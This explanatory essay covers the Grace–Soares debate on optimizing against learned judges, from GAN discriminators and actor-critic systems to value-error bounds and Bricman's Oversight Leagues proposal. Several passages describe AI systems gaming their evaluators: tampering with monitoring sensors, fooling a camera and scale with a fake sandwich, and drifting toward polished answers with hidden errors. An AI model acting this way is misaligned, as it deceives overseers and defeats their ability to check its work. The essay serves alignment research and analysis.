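| Best of 1,000 samples | 0.1% | 10 bits |
| Best of 1 million samples | 63% | 20 bits |
| The highest-scoring output of all | 100% | none fixed in advance |

The generator and the judge are the same in every row. Grace's faces correspond to the first row and Soares's challenge corresponds to the last, so both can be right about the systems they describe. The remaining dispute is over which row a powerful and useful AI system would resemble.

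An argument for Grace's view is that people could train a planner the way they train a face generator, so that it produces plans resembling good ones. Its mistakes might then be like a face generator's, which are mostly minor. If nobody built planners by maximizing a discriminator's score, it would not matter that someone could get horrifying pictures that way.

One argument for Soares's position is that people want powerful AI systems because they hope for results better than the examples, such as an excellent essay rather than a typical one. Staying near the examples makes a system safer, but it also excludes unusual plans that would work much better. Developers already optimize language and image models against reward models, although they often stop early or limit how far the model may move from its starting point.

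Some diffusion models let developers adjust this balance. They follow the slope of the log-probability of realistic outputs, $\log p(x)$, plus $w$ times the slope of a judge's score, $s(x)$, which roughly favours outputs in proportion to $p(x)\,e^{w\,s(x)}$. According to one participant in the debate, increasing $w$ in models that generate plans makes the plans score higher but also makes them less realistic.

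Another participant proposed a test closer to the real question, which was to train a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces and then use a classifier to guide it towards faces. The participant predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get this way, because they would lie outside the model's distribution. Nobody in the discussion reported trying the test.

Soares's claim that the highest-scoring image would not look human is also empirical. Plain gradient ascent against ordinary networks usually gives noise, but searches against adversarially trained versions of CLIP have produced recognisable people and scenes. Those searches stopped after a limited number of steps, so they do not show what the highest-scoring image looks like, even for a robust judge.

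### A generator without its discriminator's training

A finished GAN generator only samples, but during training it optimizes a score, and its faces become realistic partly because the discriminator keeps training too. GAN faces are therefore evidence about optimization against a retrained judge that has a large supply of real faces to learn from.

One commenter predicted that if the discriminator stopped training and the generator continued, the generator would start to make strange, non-human images. The commenter also predicted that the image with the highest discriminator score would look at least as strange as the output of DeepDream, an early program that altered pictures to increase activations in a classifier that was no longer being trained.

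The commenter had not run either test, but the earlier experiments that froze the discriminators of SN-GANs and BigGAN support the first prediction. The images deteriorated in those experiments, though the results don't show that they always did so in the way the commenter imagined.

The commenter then compared the GAN to an actor–critic system, a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. If the critic learns from people's labels and people stop providing them, the critic stops changing while the actor continues to improve its score. The actor may then find actions that the critic rates highly but people would not.

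The comparison depends on where the critic gets its information. A video game keeps supplying the score, so the critic can keep learning without further human input. In a task that only people can assess, new labels have to come from people or from another judge. The student language models that learned to write overlong answers when trained against a frozen discriminator are a real example of the second case. However, fine-tuning against a frozen preference model has improved images when the developers stopped early. Whether an actor exploits its critic soon enough to matter depends on the system and the length of training.

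### Errors that are small on average

The most detailed answer to Grace came from Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They agreed with her that some inaccuracies in learned values are harmless. Let $V(x)$ be the true value of an outcome and $V'(x)$ the learned version, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $x'$ is the best outcome by the learned version and $x^*$ is the best in truth, then

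$$V(x')\ge V'(x')-\varepsilon\ge V'(x^*)-\varepsilon\ge V(x^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

Even a perfect optimizer of the learned values would therefore lose at most $2\varepsilon$. This proves Grace's fifth premise when the errors are small everywhere.

But training cannot usually guarantee that errors are small everywhere. For example, a million possible outcomes might have true values between 0 and 1, with learned values that are exactly right for all but one, which has a true value of 0 and a learned value of 100. The average error is only 0.0001, and a random sample of outcomes would almost certainly miss the error. An optimizer that can reach every outcome would still choose the one with the error.

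Jenner and Treutlein think this kind of mistake is more likely. Their main example is an AI system that tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that everything looks fine when it is not. Learned values could agree with human values in every ordinary situation and still rate this outcome highly. The example is a possible answer to Grace's request for values that are nearly human yet catastrophic, but it alone does not show that training would produce such values.

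They also argue that faces are the wrong test, because a face generator only has to imitate existing examples. A system meant to outperform people has no examples of such performance to imitate. The obvious alternative is to optimize against a discriminator, but they point out that current discriminators do not withstand such optimization.

Faces are also easier to judge than plans, which favours the generator. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, and its appearance is nearly all that matters. A plan can look good and still turn out badly. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to put a sandwich in a room and learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. A printed picture of a sandwich and a rock of the right weight could produce the right readings on the camera and the scale, and might fool the person too.

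More data of the same kind would not correct that mistake. Jenner and Treutlein argue that it would be unsafe to optimize even a perfect prediction of what people would say about every pair of outcomes, because people can be wrong about what they see. Grace's fourth premise therefore requires both accurate learning and examples that distinguish good outcomes from ones that only look good.

Some participants thought that learning human values had never been the main difficulty. In their view, a very capable AI system would understand what people want, just as it would understand engineering, and the problem is making it act accordingly. Others replied that a network that learns values early enough could supply the system's goal, as in Hibbard's proposal. Realistic faces are some evidence that networks can learn complicated concepts before they become dangerous, but no evidence about whether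 a system that understands a concept will use it as its goal.

### Evaluators that train alongside the agent

If a frozen judge is the problem, one response is to keep training it. Paul Bricman's 2022 proposal, Oversight Leagues, applies the structure of a GAN to supervising AI systems. An agent is trained to satisfy an evaluator, and the evaluator is trained to tell the agent's behaviour from good behaviour.

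1. People provide a fixed set of good examples, such as behaviours or outcomes that they approve of.
2. The evaluator learns to score these examples higher than what the agent currently does.
3. The agent trains to raise its score.
4. The agent's new behaviour becomes a further set of bad examples, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Producing the bad examples takes no human effort, and the examples become subtler as the agent improves. Each new exploit also enters the evaluator's training data soon after the agent finds it. This is the advantage a GAN's discriminator has over a frozen one, and the experiments with retrained judges give some reason to expect it to help.

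Bricman himself was unsure how far pressure from the agent would push the evaluator towards accurate human preferences. He took it as evidence for the idea that GAN images are much closer to real images than random noise is, and he took their remaining artifacts as evidence against it. He also wondered how GANs compare with models that learn only from good examples, since that comparison would show whether the contest between the two networks adds anything.

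A critic of the proposal argued that many evaluators could fit the initial examples, and that nothing ensures training will arrive at the one people want. Discriminator theory gives this objection some support, because the usual GAN losses do not determine the discriminator's score away from the training samples. Bad examples from the agent rule out some wrong evaluators, but only those that misjudge something the agent has already done.

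The supply of correct labels is a harder problem. A face GAN can use the same photographs throughout training, because they remain correct examples of faces however good the generator becomes. The label "generated" is also always correct for the generator's output, so nobody has to judge a new image to label it.

An evaluator of new behaviour cannot rely on this. Suppose an agent discovers a solution that is better than any of the good examples. It never occurs among them, so $p=0$, and an ideal discriminator gives it a score of

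$$D^*=\frac{0}{0+q}=0.$$

A dangerous new action also gets a score of 0, so the evaluator can't score the better solution higher unless it generalizes correctly from the examples or someone labels the new behaviour. If training succeeded completely, the agent would reproduce the good examples and do nothing better.

That may be acceptable for some tasks. In the distillation experiments, a stronger model could write a reference answer to any new prompt, so the student always had something better to imitate. This fails when no stronger model exists and no person can produce the answer. People may still recognise a good result they could not have produced, but they then have to assess each new kind of behaviour correctly.

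Frequent labels do not help if they are systematically wrong. Suppose an agent can give a correct answer that looks untidy or a polished answer with a hidden error. If people approve of the first 60% of the time and the second 80% of the time, a judge with unlimited fresh labels will learn exactly those rates, and an agent that trains against it will move towards the polished errors. Retraining makes the judge better at predicting approval, which here differs from quality.

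Bricman suggested letting the evaluator request more good examples from people, so that it would not depend entirely on the original set. This would ease the shortage where people can provide or recognise such examples. How well it would work depends on how accurately people can judge behaviour beyond their own abilities, and how much help from other AI systems improves that accuracy. Both are empirical questions that cannot be resolved by studying generated faces, because people judge faces so easily.
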